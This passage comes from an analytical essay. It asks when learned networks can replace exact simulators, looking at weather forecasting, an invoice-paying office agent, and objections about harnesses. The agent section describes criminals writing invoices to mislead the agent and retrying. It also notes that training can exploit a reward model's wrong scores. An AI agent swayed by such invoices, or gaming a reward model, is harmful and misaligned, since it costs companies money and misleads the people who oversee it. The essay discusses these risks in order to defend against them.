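1. *How much does an exact step cost?* Subtracting AlphaTensor's 4,096 numbers costs almost nothing, so a network would only add expense and errors. Timing one of AlphaDev's programs takes 10 million runs, so predicting the time saves a great deal.
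2. *Where do true outcomes come from?* A network needs many real results to learn from, and more when conditions change. MuZero-RC got them from the encoder and AlphaProof from Lean. If the simulator is the only source, it has to stay at least for training.
3. *Does use resemble training?* KataGo's networks failed on rings of stones that were rare in self-play, even though they had learned from millions of games.
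4. *How many predictions follow one another without a correction?* Small errors build up over a long chain. MuZero-RC sees a real result after every frame, which keeps its chains short.
5. *Is average accuracy enough, or can one error ruin the result?* A slightly bad choice of setting makes one video frame a little worse. One invalid step makes a proof worthless.
6. *Can anyone exploit the errors?* This includes opponents, such as the programs trained to beat KataGo, and also the system's own search or training, which can find errors without anyone intending it, as happened in the generated version of Doom.

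### Applying the questions to weather

No simulator can compute the weather exactly, so a learned network would replace one approximation with another. GraphCast produces a ten-day forecast in less than a minute, while a physics-based forecast occupies a supercomputer for much longer. Even a network that was only as accurate as the physics-based model would therefore be useful, because a weather service could run more forecasts from slightly different starting conditions.

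Forecasters get new data on actual weather from the whole world every day, and they can observe storms without having to cause them. But there is only one history to learn from. An event that strikes a given place once a century will, on average, have occurred there less than once since 1940. Networks can learn from similar events elsewhere, although this is harder to test for the most extreme events.

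In practice, the data a network runs on may not match the data it was trained on. *Domain-Adaptive Data Assimilation for Global AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) explains that a network trained on ERA5 has to start its real forecasts from different data, because forecasters can't wait for the reanalysis. Its method keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts the starting conditions until the predictions agree with observations at the start time and six hours later. To prepare WeatherNext 3 for ECMWF's May 2026 upgrade of its physics model, Rasp and colleagues trained it on experimental output from the new version, going back to January. A warming climate will also bring conditions that are rare in the records.

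WeatherNext 3 forecasts 15 days ahead in 60 six-hour steps. Each forecast starts from recent data, so errors don't carry over from one forecast to the next. ECMWF's learned forecasts extend further, up to six weeks ahead, but Snell (2026) describes them as experimental in *AIFS-SUBS*. Six weeks would take 168 six-hour steps.

Average accuracy is enough for many users, such as someone deciding when to hang out washing or an electricity company balancing supply over thousands of hours, but not for a coastal town in the path of a hurricane. A weather service therefore has to test the network separately on rare, dangerous events, and has good reason to keep a physics model whose errors may differ from the network's.

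A learned model is much safer to use for weather than for Go or proof search, because the atmosphere doesn't react to weaknesses in the forecast. People could still tamper with the observations, so a forecasting service has to check the data it feeds into the network, as it already does for its physics model.

These answers support using a network to make the forecast, as weather services already do. They give less support for dropping the physics models used to produce analyses and reanalyses, at least until global forecasts made from observations alone are as accurate.

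### Applying the questions to an office agent

Suppose a company wants an agent to read suppliers' invoices in its email, enter them in a spreadsheet and prepare the payments. A developer might use a language model to predict what each click will do, so that the agent can plan ahead and practise.

A test copy of the spreadsheet recalculates a column exactly in a fraction of a second, while a language model is slower and can get the total wrong. No exact simulator exists for the supplier's reply to an email, and the agent can't send the message several times to see which wording works best. A learned model would be most useful there, though it would have to predict a person's behaviour.

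Some true outcomes are also easy to obtain. For example, code can compare the agent's spreadsheet with the correct entries for thousands of practice invoices. Start-ups have built copies of Amazon and Gmail for agents to practise on, according to the title of a 2025 report in the *‘RL scaling’ directory*. But people may learn whether the agent should have questioned an unusual invoice only weeks later, when a supplier complains or an auditor looks at the accounts.

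The practice environment won't match every company's software, because each company has its own forms, approval rules and exceptions, and updates can move a button overnight. Agents trained in a copied mailbox would also have corresponded with invented people. Such differences can make agents less successful. When Li and colleagues replayed agents' actions from a simulated shop in the real one, the agents' success fell by a third.

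How many steps the model must predict in a row depends on what the developer uses it for. When the agent works in the real software, it can look at the screen after every click, so predicting a few steps ahead may be enough. When the agent practices entirely inside the model, an early mistake by the model about which file is open can make the next hundred steps meaningless.

Tolerance for errors varies just as much between parts of the task. A clumsy sentence in a draft email does little harm because someone can edit it. But if the agent makes 10,000 payments a year and gets 99.9 percent of them right, ten go wrong, and the company may not be able to recover the money. Code that checks each account number against an approved list costs almost nothing and catches every payment to an unlisted account.

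Fraud makes this worse because a criminal can send the company an invoice written to mislead the agent, see whether the payment arrives, and try again with different wording. The 99.9 percent figure is then a poor guide to the risk, because it covers ordinary invoices. Training the agent may expose similar weaknesses if a learned model assigns the rewards, since an entry that the model wrongly scores as correct gets the same reward as a correct one.

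In this task, a learned model could reasonably suggest actions, predict replies and provide some of the agent's practice. The real spreadsheet program should still do the arithmetic. Payment limits, access rights and the list of approved accounts belong in code that the agent can't change, and a person should approve exceptions.

### Objections to the premises

The first premise treats every part of an AI system as doing a simulator's jobs, but many parts do something else. A harness, for example, sends emails, changes files and enforces permissions. A network that perfectly predicts an email's effect does not send the email, just as MuZero's learned model did not place stones on the real board. A defender can answer that the premise need only cover the parts that plan, predict and judge. *Hidden Technical Debt of AI Systems* describes planning loops and stopping rules that do resemble a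 search and a value estimate, and these are the parts it expects to disappear.

It is also hard to tell how much of a harness a new model has absorbed. Latent Space quotes Łukasz Kaiser, a co-inventor of the transformer, as finding the cause of a recent jump in agents' abilities hard to pin down, because the harness, the later stages of training and the underlying models had all changed. To measure absorption, a developer would have to run the old and new models both with and without the same piece of code. If the old model needs the code and the new one does equally well without it, the new model has absorbed what the code did.

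One objection to the second premise is that the replacement in games was only partial. Every program in the series relied on a real referee in training, and the strongest chess programs still search with exact rules. Yet AlphaGo's successors dropped rollouts, MuZero's search dropped the rules, and networks needed less search as they improved, both in Jones's Hex experiments and in AlphaProof. The premise therefore holds for some jobs, and anyone who defends it by citing games has to specify which job they mean.

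One objection to the third premise is that games are unusually convenient. A program can easily play millions of them, every game has a definite result, and the rules never change. An office agent has none of these advantages outside a test environment. The best reply is weather forecasting, where networks overtook the physics model on many measures even though the data come from a single history, the rules are known only approximately, and the starting data change with each upgrade. Those networks depended more on decades of good records than on the convenience of a game. The reply is weaker when an agent's own actions determine what happens next, because records of other people's choices may not cover the agent's.

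Even if all three premises are true, people may keep external parts for reasons other than performance. People keep Lean because they can trust a proof it has checked, regardless of who or what wrote it. A company may keep a payment limit in code because an auditor can read it. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues find that scaffolds explain more of the variation in price and performance in their data than models do, and that changing the scaffold can change a model's efficiency on a benchmark a hundredfold. A defender can reply that these data describe present models and that the differences may shrink. The same researchers find that a scaffold that helps one model can hinder another, as one would expect if some models already do part of the scaffold's work.
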